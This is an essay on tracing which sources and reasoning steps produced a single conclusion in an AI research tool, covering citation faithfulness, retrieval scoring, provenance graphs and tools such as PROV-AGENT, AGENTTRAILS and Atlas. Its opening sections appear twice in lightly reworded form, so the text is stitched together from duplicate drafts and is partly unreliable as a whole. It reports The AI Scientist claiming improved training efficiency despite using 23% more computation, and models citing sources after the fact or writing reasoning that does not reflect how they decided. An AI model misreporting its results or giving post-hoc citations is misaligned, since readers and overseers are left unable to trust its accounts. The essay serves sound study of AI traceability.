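# Explaining a single AI research conclusion: which sources and reasoning steps produced it

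## What it means to explain one AI-generated conclusion

An AI research tool takes a question in ordinary language, searches for relevant documents, and returns a written answer with citations. It uses a large language model, a program that generates text after being trained on a very large body of text. Explaining one of the tool's conclusions means establishing afterwards which documents it found, which of them affected that particular statement, what came from the model's training instead, and which intermediate steps mattered. Researchers in information retrieval, machine learning interpretability and data provenance (the study of where data came from and how it was changed along the way) have each worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

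A conclusion, or claim, is one checkable statement in an AI system's output. A run is one execution of the system, from the user's question to the finished text. The trace of a run is whatever the system recorded during it, such as search queries, retrieved pages, calls to outside tools, notes and the final answer.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a research tool whether a treatment prevents relapse. The tool's report includes the sentence "The treatment cut relapses by 40%", with a citation to one paper. Two sources are relevant. One has 40 relapses among 200 untreated patients, and the other has 24 relapses among 200 treated patients. Neither source contains the figure "40%".

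### One output and the model in general

Much of the published research on language models describes a model in general: what its developers trained it on, how it tends to behave, and how often it is right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a citation accuracy of 40–80% across AI systems that write research reports, based on an evaluation called DeepTRACE. If the tool in the relapse case is at the top of that range, a reader with no other information may reasonably start by assuming an 80% chance that its citation is good. But the reader can't use that average to determine whether this particular citation is good, or where the "40%" in the relapse case came from.

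Average accuracy, however precisely measured, cannot explain how a model reached a particular conclusion. Suppose the same model runs twice on the same question. In one run, the search returns both sources and the model calculates the percentage from the counts. In the other, the search returns a news item with "40%" in the headline, and the model copies it. Both reports contain the same sentence. The model's training, weights (the numbers set during training) and average accuracy are also the same in both runs, so they cannot distinguish one from the other. An explanation of the conclusion has to identify what happened in the run that produced it.

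General facts about the model still help, mostly by ruling out explanations. If the developers finished training the model before either paper existed in any form, the model cannot have learned the counts from those papers. A known habit of the model, such as a tendency to round percentages, helps an investigator decide which possibilities to test, but the investigator still has to test them.

### Two kinds of system

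The simpler kind of research tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in a single pass. A search component takes the user's question and returns a handful of passages. Software puts the question and these passages in the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input, and the model writes the answer. In the relapse case, the context might hold five passages, two of which contain the patient counts.

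*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes three ways a system could produce the citations in that answer. In the first, the model answers without any documents, and a later step looks for sources to cite. In the second, the model receives documents before answering, but a separate search, independent of those documents, adds the citations. Wallat and colleagues count the citations in both designs as unfaithful by construction, since they cannot reflect how the answer arose. In the third, the model writes its citations as it writes the answer, so they may reflect what it used, though nothing guarantees this. The citations look the same to a reader in all three cases.

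Besides the passages, the model can draw on its parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights without any source in its context. A model trained on text about a well-known trial may state the trial's result whether or not the search finds the paper.

A deep research agent works in many steps, often with several instances of a model. Rasheed and colleagues describe a common pipeline. A planning step breaks the user's objective into sub-tasks, some of which depend on the results of others. An execution step carries out the sub-tasks by searching, calling tools and running code, using error messages to correct failed attempts. A synthesis step combines the tool outputs, logs and retrieved sources into a continuous text with citations. A reviewer, typically another model instance, then criticises the draft. Rasheed and colleagues add that the reviewer often works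 from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that a report is internally consistent but miss a mistake in the plan.

The main difference for explaining a sentence is how many steps separate it from its sources. In single-pass RAG, the model writes the claim directly from the retrieved passage. In an agent, one instance may have read the paper on untreated patients and another the paper on treated patients, while a third wrote the sentence about relapses from their notes, without either paper in its context. An error at any of these steps carries into every later step.

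Both kinds of system may also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. The model generates this text too, so it may not show how the answer arose, even if it appears to. According to earlier research that Wallat and colleagues summarise, models rely heavily on such text in some tasks and in others produce it only after reaching an answer.

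### What happened, what influenced the conclusion, what supports it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing the behaviour of AI agents. It argues for distinguishing what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports the outcome, because different evidence settles each question. It represents a run as a graph with a different type of link for each kind of relation.

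If the system kept a good trace, an investigator can see which queries it sent, which pages came back, and whether the two sources were in the context before the model wrote "40%".

A source or reasoning step influenced a sentence if the sentence would have been different without it. Reading a log cannot establish this, because a passage can be in a model's context without affecting the output. The basic test is ablation, which means removing one part of the input or process and checking whether the output changes. Ablation is usually combined with replay, which means running the system again, either unchanged or with one thing altered.

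Whether a source supports a claim depends only on the content of each. Readers can check this by comparing the two, and someone who has never seen the system and doesn't know that an AI wrote the claim can do so as well as anyone.

A source's influence on a conclusion and its support for that conclusion can each occur without the other. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's stored memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the relapse case, suppose one search result was an advertisement for another drug with the words "up to 40% fewer relapses", and the figure disappears from the report when an investigator deletes the advertisement and runs the system again. The advertisement influenced the conclusion but provides no evidence about the treatment.

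Wallat and colleagues give an example of a source that supports an answer but may not have influenced it. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's night-life, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have known the answer from training and then cited a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, and the citation is correct. A reader could notice a problem only if the model cited the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues therefore consider a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

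A higher-stakes dispute from September 2026 has this structure. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, some 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, the company narrowed these to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its work. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence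 really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, the group had used Claude for code, manuscripts and administration, and Mestre had shared drafts describing the enzymes with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The public has an outline of what happened. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes, and the agents wrote their own search software, but the company did not describe the exact prompts. The two sides hardly differ on whether the evidence supports the finding. DNA sequences can show whether the repeats sit beside the gene, and Mestre agrees that the pattern is real but says he found it first. What the system does in nature remains unknown. Confirming the finding in a laboratory would not resolve the dispute, which is about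 what influenced the conclusion.

The similarity between the agents' result and Mestre's also does not settle whether the agents used his unpublished work. Mestre found the overlap striking, but the agents analysed raw data from a 2022 experiment that his group had also analysed, and two groups working on the same data may well reach the same result. He allowed that "coincidences happen" and that nobody could be sure without a closer look at what the agents did. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* correctly notes that nothing established so far shows that Anthropic used his unpublished work. Anthropic's reply is largely about the model in general. If true, it rules out one way his drafts could have reached the agents, but it does not explain how one agent came to single out this enzyme.

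### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification." The terms come from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), though Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is much older. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lays out, discovery covers the thinking that led someone to an idea, and justification covers the defence of the idea as correct. How a chemist arrived at a hypothesis is then a topic for psychology or history, and the merit of the hypothesis depends on the evidence alone. What happened and what influenced the conclusion are questions about discovery, and whether the conclusion is supported is a question about justification.

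Reichenbach's own text has a further idea in it that fits the case of AI reports rather well. Actual thinking, he observed, is vague and fluctuating, and it skips steps that a complete exposition would need. The theory of knowledge therefore puts something else in its place, a "rational reconstruction": a justifiable series of operations that runs from the same starting point to the same result and replaces the real links between them. His illustration is the mathematician, whose way of finding a theorem differs from the way of presenting it to the public. It is no objection to such a reconstruction, in his view, that nobody actually thought that way. (The reconstruction still has to correspond to actual thinking in some measure. This is one reason why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that his distinction is more complicated than the version that became standard.)

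A cited report from an AI tool has the form of a rational reconstruction, in which presentable reasoning connects sources to a claim. The report justifies the claim only if that reasoning holds, and it may not show how the tool actually reached the claim. Few people read a published proof as a record of how the mathematician found it, but it is natural to read a citation as both the support for a claim and its origin. Wallat and colleagues note that even the dictionary sense of "to attribute" is to explain something by indicating its cause.

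One might object that how the system reached the 40% shouldn't matter if the evidence supports it. I think this is mostly right for a reader who can check the sentence completely against every relevant source, at least when it comes to whether the sentence is true.

An AI research tool takes a question in ordinary language, searches for documents that bear on it, and returns a written answer with citations.

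## What it means to explain one AI-generated conclusion

An AI research tool takes a question in ordinary language, searches for relevant documents, and returns a written answer with citations. At its centre is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate new text. Explaining one conclusion in an answer means establishing afterwards which documents the tool found, which of them affected the conclusion, what came from the model's training instead, and which intermediate steps mattered. Researchers in information retrieval, machine learning interpretability and data provenance (the study of where data came from and what happened to it on the way) have each worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

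A conclusion, or claim, is one checkable statement in the output. A run is one execution of the system, from the user's question to the finished text. A trace is whatever the system recorded during the run, such as search queries, retrieved pages, calls to outside tools, notes and the final answer.

Suppose a user asks a research tool whether a treatment prevents relapse. The tool's report contains the sentence "The treatment cut relapses by 40%" and cites one paper, but two sources are relevant. One has 40 relapses among 200 untreated patients, the other has 24 among 200 treated patients, and neither contains the figure "40%".

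### One output and the model in general

Much of the published research on language models describes a model's general properties, such as what its developers trained it on, how it tends to behave and how often it is right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a citation accuracy of 40–80% across AI systems that write research reports, a range taken from an evaluation called DeepTRACE. If the tool in the relapse case is at the top of that range, a reader who knows nothing else may reasonably start from an 80% chance that its citation is accurate. But that average doesn't show whether this particular citation is accurate, or where the tool got its "40%".

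Explaining a single conclusion requires information about the run that produced it, which better averages would not provide. Imagine two runs of the same model on the same question. In one, the search returns both sources and the model calculates the percentage from the counts. In the other, the search returns a news item with "40%" in the headline, and the model copies it. Both reports contain the same sentence. The model's training, its weights (the numbers that training fixed) and its average accuracy are identical in the two runs, so they cannot show how either run arrived at the figure.

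General facts about the model still help, mostly by ruling out explanations. If the developers finished training the model before either paper existed in any form, the model cannot have learned the counts from those papers. An investigator can use a known habit of the model, such as a tendency to round percentages, to choose which explanations to test, but still has to test them.

### Two kinds of system

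The simpler kind of research tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in a single pass. A search component takes the user's question and returns a handful of passages. Software then places these passages beside the question in the model's context (the text it receives as input), and the model writes the answer. In the relapse case, the context might hold five passages, two of which contain the patient counts.

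A system could have produced the citations in that answer in several ways, which all look alike on the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe these methods in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In some systems, the model answers without any documents and a later step looks for something to cite. Others show the model documents but attach the citations in a second search, independent of the passages the model had in its context. Wallat and colleagues count the citations in both designs as unfaithful by construction, since they cannot reflect how the answer arose. In other systems, the model writes its citations as it writes the answer. Those citations may reflect what the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

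Besides the passages, the model can draw on its parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights without any source in its context. If the training text described a well-known trial, the model may state the trial's result whether or not the search finds the paper.

A deep research agent works in many steps, often with several instances of a model. Rasheed and colleagues describe a common pipeline. A planning step breaks the user's objective into sub-tasks, some of which depend on the results of others. An execution step carries them out by searching, calling tools and running code, retrying after errors. A synthesis step combines the tool outputs, logs and retrieved sources into continuous text, and a reviewer agent criticises the draft. The reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that a report is internally consistent but miss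 a mistake in the plan.

When explaining a sentence, the main difference between single-pass RAG and an agent is the number of steps between source and claim. Single-pass RAG generates the claim from the retrieved passage in one step. In an agent, one instance may have processed the paper on untreated patients and another the paper on treated patients, while a third wrote the sentence about relapses from their notes, with neither paper in its context. An error at any of these steps can carry into all the later ones.

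Both kinds of system may also produce a chain of thought, reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. Because the model generates this text too, it may not accurately record how the answer arose. Wallat and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that models rely heavily on such text in some tasks but merely produce it after the fact in others.

### What happened, what influenced the conclusion, what supports it

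In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on tracing the behaviour of AI agents. They argue for treating what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it as separate questions, because each requires different evidence to answer. They represent a run as a graph with a different type of link for each kind of relation.

If the system kept a good trace, an investigator can see which queries it sent, which pages came back, and whether the two sources were in the context before the model wrote "40%".

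A source or reasoning step influenced a sentence if the sentence would have come out differently without it. Reading a log is usually not enough to establish this, because a passage can be in a model's context without affecting the output. The basic test is ablation, which means removing one part of the input or process and checking whether the output changes. Ablation is usually combined with replay, which means running the system again, either unchanged or with one thing altered.

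Whether a source supports a claim depends only on the content of the two. A reader can check this by comparing them, and does so just as well without having seen the system or knowing that an AI wrote the claim.

A source can influence a conclusion without supporting it, and the reverse can also happen. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's stored memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the relapse case, suppose one search result was an advertisement for a different drug with the words "up to 40% fewer relapses", and the figure reliably disappears from the report when an investigator deletes the advertisement and reruns the system. The advertisement then influenced the conclusion, but it is not evidence about the treatment.

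A source can support a statement without having influenced it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may equally have had the answer from training and then cited a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical and the citation is correct in both cases. A reader can spot a problem only if the model instead cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

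A dispute from September 2026 has this structure. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, a further selection narrowed these to 20, and one agent flagged a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual-looking enzyme.

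Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published this work, but it had used Claude for code, manuscripts and administration, and Mestre had shared drafts with it that described the enzymes, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

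The public knows roughly what happened. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes, and the agents wrote their own search software, but the company did not describe the exact prompts. The two sides hardly differ on whether the evidence supports the finding. DNA sequences can show whether the repeats sit beside the gene, and Mestre agrees that the pattern is real but complains that he found it first. What the system does in nature remains unknown. The two sides disagree about what influenced the agents' conclusion, and confirming the finding in a laboratory would not help resolve that.

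Resemblance does not settle the question either, because two parties who work on the same data may well reach the same result. The agents analysed raw data from a 2022 experiment that Mestre's group had also analysed. Mestre found the overlap striking, but he allowed that "coincidences happen" and that nobody could be sure without a closer look at what the AI did. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* fairly states that nothing established so far shows that Anthropic used his unpublished work. Anthropic's reply is largely about the model in general. If true, it rules out the possibility that his drafts reached the agents through training, but it does not explain how one agent came to single out this enzyme.

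### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". The terms come from Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), though Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is much older. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lays out, discovery covers the thinking that actually led someone to an idea, and justification covers the defence of the idea as correct. How a chemist arrived at a hypothesis is then a topic for psychology or history, while the hypothesis's merit depends on the evidence alone. The questions of what happened and what influenced the conclusion belong to discovery, and the question of support belongs to justification.

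Reichenbach's own text has a further idea in it that fits AI reports rather well. Actual thinking, he observed, is vague and fluctuating, and it skips steps that a complete exposition would need. The theory of knowledge therefore puts something else in its place, a "rational reconstruction": a justifiable series of operations that runs from the same starting point to the same result and replaces the real links between them. His illustration is the mathematician, whose way of finding a theorem differs from the way of presenting it to the public. It is no objection to such a reconstruction, in his view, that actual thinking does not conform to it. (He did want the reconstruction to stay tied to actual thought, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that his distinction is more complicated than the version that became standard.)

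A cited report from an AI tool has the form of a rational reconstruction, with a presentable path from sources to a claim. As a justification, the report is only as good as that path. Readers can be misled if they also take the path as a record of how the tool reached the claim. Few people read a published proof as a record of how the mathematician found it, but it is natural to read a citation both as "this backs the claim up" and as "this is where the claim came from". Wallat and colleagues note that even the dictionary sense of "to attribute" is to explain something by indicating a cause.

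Most readers need to know how the system reached the 40% figure because they can't check it against every relevant source. A reader who could would have little need to know, since even a lucky guess can be supported by the evidence. Wallat and colleagues argue that documents in law and medicine are complex enough to make judging correctness difficult, so readers rely on the assumption that the system really worked from them. The run also determines which evidence the reader sees. A cited paper may support a claim while three others, which the system found and left out, count against it. And someone who wants to correct a wrong figure needs to know which step introduced it.

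### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explainability research distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it carries legal weight and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

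Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. Raters don't already know how the model reached its decision, or they wouldn't need the explanation, so they can only report how convincing it sounds. Measuring whether explanations help users do better doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

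Erasure, a form of ablation, tests faithfulness by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass such tests on every input, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, and they allow that an explanation of one decision may be good enough to use even if the method that produced it fails in other cases. If so, explaining a single conclusion does not require a method that works in every case.

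Readers can also easily mistake a plausible account for a supported one. One account of the relapse figure might be that the system found the two papers, compared the relapse counts and calculated the reduction. Readers would find this highly plausible because they know a competent person would have done the same, but that is no evidence that the system did so in this run.

### What a sceptical reader would ask about the 40%

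- Which of the two sources, if either, is the paper in the citation? Can a reader who opens only that paper get to 40% from it?
- Did both sources enter the model's context, or did the search list one of them without the system ever opening it?
- Do 40 relapses in 200 patients and 24 in 200 amount to a 40% reduction, and a reduction in what?
- The number 40 already stands in one of the sources, as a count of relapses. Did the percentage come from a calculation, or from that count with a percent sign added?
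- Did some other page in the run, perhaps a press release, contain "40%" ready-made?
- Would the model have produced the figure from its training, with no documents at all?
- If an investigator removed the source on untreated patients and ran the system again, would the sentence still contain 40%? Would it contain 40% on a second run with nothing removed?
- If the model wrote out a calculation, did the figure result from it, or did the model write the calculation around a figure that it already had?
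- In a system with several model instances, which of them introduced the number, and what did it have in its context at the time?
- Did the run turn up a study in which the treatment made no difference, and did the report leave it out?
- The counts come from separate sources. Did both studies follow similar patients for the same length of time and define relapse in the same way? If not, what justifies the word "cut"?

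## What the record of a run shows and omits

An explanation of a conclusion has to start with the search, because a document that never entered the model's context could have affected the answer only through training.

### How a passage reaches the model

Research tools often rewrite the user's question before they search. A model might turn "Does this treatment prevent relapse?" into the query "treatment relapse", and that wording favours some documents over others.

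Before a search runs, indexing software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, so that the search can return the relevant part of a long paper. The split can separate a number from the words that explain it. If a table's heading and rows fall in different passages, the search may return "24 of 200" without the heading that identifies these patients as treated. An investigator who has only the paper's address will not notice this, so the trace needs to include the text of each passage the search returned.

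The search component scores the passages against the query, ranks them, and passes on those above a cut-off, such as the top five or everything over a minimum score. BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s that remains in wide use, works from word counts. For a query Q and a passage D, it adds up one number for each query term t:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / ( f + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L) )

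Here f is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length. The constant k limits how much repetition can add, and b sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare terms more weight. If n of the N passages in the collection contain the term, a common version is:

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

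Suppose the collection in the relapse case has 1,000 passages, of which 50 contain "relapse" and 300 contain "treatment". "Relapse" then has a weight of 2.99 and "treatment" has a weight of 1.20. With k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, three passages of exactly average length score as follows.

| Passage | From "relapse" | From "treatment" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on treated patients | 4.11 (2 occurrences) | 1.89 (3 occurrences) | 6.00 |
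| Advertisement for another drug | 2.99 (1 occurrence) | 1.89 (3 occurrences) | 4.88 |
| Paper on untreated patients | 4.11 (2 occurrences) | 0 (no occurrences) | 4.11 |

If the cut-off is two passages, the model receives the advertisement but not the paper on untreated patients. The breakdown shows that the paper ranks too low because it has the word "untreated" where the query has "treatment", and plain BM25 treats these as unrelated words. A single occurrence of "treatment" would have added 1.20 to the paper's score and lifted it to second place. If this was the only search, the model cannot have calculated the 40% figure from the two papers.

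Many tools use embeddings instead of word counts, or combine the two. A neural network converts the query and each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. A passage's score is usually the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. This method may well find the paper on untreated patients, but its score can't be broken down in the same way.

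The cosine is also a sum, but no coordinate stands for a word, and the share that any one coordinate contributes has no fixed meaning. For example, the query vector (0.6, 0.8) and the passage vector (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Rotating both by the same angle can turn the query into (1, 0) and the passage into (0.96, −0.28). The similarity is still 0.96, but all of it now comes from the first coordinate. Rotating the query and every passage in the collection this way would leave every ranking unchanged.

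An investigator can measure the effect of deleting a word from the passage by recomputing the score without it. The effects of separate deletions need not add up to the score, because the network computes the vector from all the words together. Some retrieval models keep one vector per word and add up the best match for each query word. The score is then a sum over query words again, although each word's vector still depends on its neighbours.

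A high score of either kind explains why a passage was available to the model, but gives no reason to believe a claim. Rasheed and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas support runs in one direction, from evidence to claim. A paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it doesn't mention the same things, so a search may return both with similar scores. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training cannot fix this. That is true of the score but not necessarily of the whole system, because a model given the text of both papers can still detect that they disagree.

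### What the system did not read

The search component has already scored the passages below the cut-off, so saving the full ranked list takes little more than storage space. But an outside search engine usually returns only a limited number of results, so even a complete log ends at the last result returned.

Blocked pages are harder to recognise in a log. A publisher's server may answer a request for a paywalled paper with a login page or an abstract, and report the request as successful. Unless the log includes the returned text, it will show a successful visit and no sign that the system never obtained the paper. Similarly, in a trial of Atlas, a workspace for reviewing long agent runs, one researcher had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the more detailed record showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

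A log doesn't show the searches a system never made. An investigator can find some of them by comparing the logged queries with the system's own plan, but needs outside knowledge to find a gap in the plan itself. Rasheed and colleagues describe an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research, in which the system presented micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent as new, although it is a standard technique. The system's keyword searches had failed to connect its description with the established terminology, and someone who knew the field had to notice this.

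Wang and colleagues formally define an omitted source as one that was available to the run but that an annotator or a model judges to support none of the claims in the answer. They separate this from a citation error, where the answer cites a source that doesn't support the claim, and from an attribution gap, where the answer fails to cite a source that does. For example, a trial in which the treatment made no difference would count as omitted if the system retrieved it but the report didn't mention its result.

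Each paper behind the 40% figure has only half of the counts, so neither supports the figure alone. If the report takes nothing else from them, both papers count as omitted under the definition, even if the model calculated the figure from them. The survey's "candidate" links partly make up for this by marking sources that may have contributed to a claim but that the graph doesn't record as supporting or invalidating it.

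### Provenance graphs

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for describing the origin of data. It has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a retrieved page. An activity is a process, such as a search. An agent is the person, organisation or software responsible for an activity. In the relapse case, the writing activity *used* the passage on treated patients, *generated* the sentence, and *was associated with* one model instance. By following these links backwards from the sentence, an investigator can list everything that went into it.

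PROV has no link to show that one thing is a good reason to believe another. Wang and colleagues keep its basic relations, make several others more precise, and add support and contradiction. The resulting nine relations fall into four families, based on the kind of evidence that establishes them. The last column of the table lists the possible origins of each kind of link.

| Family | Relation | When it holds | Example from the relapse case | Possible origin |
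|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One content gives sufficient reason to accept another | A review that reports a 40% reduction supports the claim | Inferred or declared |
| | Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | Two pages give different relapse counts for the same patients | Inferred or declared |
| | Invalidate | Later information of at least equal authority makes an item unusable | The journal corrects the count of 24 | Inferred or declared |
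| Content derivation | Derive | One content is a transformation of another | An agent's note condenses a paper's results | Inferred or declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | An item or step causes another step to happen at all | A failed download sets off a new search | Instrumented or inferred |
| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or earlier step | Without the abstract, the next query would have had other words | Inferred |
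| Procedural dependence | Use | The runtime supplies an item to a step | The writing step receives five passages | Instrumented |
| | Generate | A step produces an item | The writing step produces the sentence | Instrumented |
| | Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | An agent overwrites a saved count | Instrumented or inferred |

The runtime, the software that operates the agent, records an instrumented link as the event happens. A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards, either by judging the contents or by running a test such as ablation. A declared link is one that the agent itself asserts.

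Use and Depend-on links are the easiest to confuse. Every passage in the context has a Use link to the writing step, whether or not it affected the sentence, so Use links show only which passages may have influenced it. Wang and colleagues also don't treat order as a relation. If a search comes just before a sentence in the log, the graph has a timestamp for each but no link between them until someone establishes one.

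A citation that the model generates is a declared link, the weakest kind in the survey's grading. When the model places a citation after the 40% sentence, the runtime can reliably log that the model produced those characters. But the citation itself is the only evidence of a connection between the paper and the claim, and the model may not have compared the two during the run. A reader can open the source to check whether it supports the claim, but that creates a new, inferred link and doesn't make the original citation better evidence of how the claim arose. The reasons a model writes down for its own choices are also declared.

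This grading affects how a developer should spend money on traceability. Wang and colleagues argue that no level of detail in logging can produce a Depend-on or Support link. They recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a fixed procedure by which people judge support. The advice seems sound, provided that the log includes the ranked results and the text of the pages, because no later replay or judgment can recover those once they are gone.

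### Building a graph from a run

Developers can reconstruct dependencies from a finished log, ask the agent to state them as it works, or set up the software to record them during the run. They have tried all three approaches in recent systems.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It extends W3C PROV with activities for tool calls and model calls. Developers add a short marker to each tool's code and a wrapper around the model. During the run, the software saves every tool's inputs and outputs, each prompt and response, and the model's name and settings. A central service combines these records into one graph. The method cannot be applied to a run that finished before developers added the markers.

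Souza and colleagues tried it on a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent that calls GPT-4o uses simulation scores to choose a control setting for each printed layer, and each choice affects the next. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still in development, so they demonstrated five example queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. One query traces a decision back to the first sensor data, and another retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. They don't report how many dependencies the graph misses. Another query is meant to find how a decision influenced later activities, but it follows *used* and *generated* links, so in the survey's terms it finds the steps that the decision could have influenced.

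*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary logs to trace links between tool calls after a run. The software takes a chronological list of calls and responses and extracts identifying strings from each response, such as filenames, web addresses and storage numbers. If one of these strings appears in the arguments of a later call, the software links the two calls. It then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these as candidate links. Finally, a language model proposes corrections to the draft graph, and the software accepts only those that respect the order of events and the graph's format. The final graph distinguishes exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections, so a reader can decide how much to trust each link.

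Exact matching should work well for files, which keep their names, but less well for facts. If a model takes the number 40 from one page and later uses it in a calculation, the shared value is weak evidence of a link, because 40 could have come from many places. The activities in the graph are tool calls, so the graph omits the step in which a model turns passages into a sentence. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics calculation and on gene-set analyses. They have annotated 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces as a test set, and they call the early results promising but report no accuracy figures.

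*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is meant for researchers who return to a run hours after starting it. It runs its own agent and displays the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Linked views show the papers, hypotheses and experiments from each step. The software creates some of the links, for example when the agent passes a hypothesis's identifier to the tool that runs an experiment. Other links depend on what the agent writes. Its instructions tell it to name the items it focused on in a step, and explain that the tree uses these names to connect an analysis to its sources.

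These instructions make some branches of the tree hard to interpret. In one phase of each research cycle, the agent is told to list two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. The runs in the study averaged 22 deferred options each. Some of these may be real alternatives that the agent weighed, and others may exist because the agent was told to list some, but the tree doesn't show which are which.

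Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. Their median rating of how well they could tell what the agent had decided and why was 6.0 out of 7 for Atlas and 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. The ordinary workspace also contained the deferred and ruled-out directions, as text in a long transcript, so Atlas's tree mainly made existing information easier to find. Six of the participants went on to use Atlas for about a week. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not whether people verify a run more accurately with Atlas. This matters because a clear tree of declared links could raise a reader's confidence without raising their accuracy.

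### Why a log does not show that a claim follows

Rasheed and colleagues argue that even a complete log leaves out what a reader most needs. It records the actions and outputs of a run, but not why the agent made a choice or how a piece of evidence supports a claim. Their main example again comes from The AI Scientist, which was asked to make neural network training more efficient while keeping accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and its report still claimed improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and the results, but according to Rasheed and colleagues, the evaluators needed hours to piece together what the system had been optimising for.

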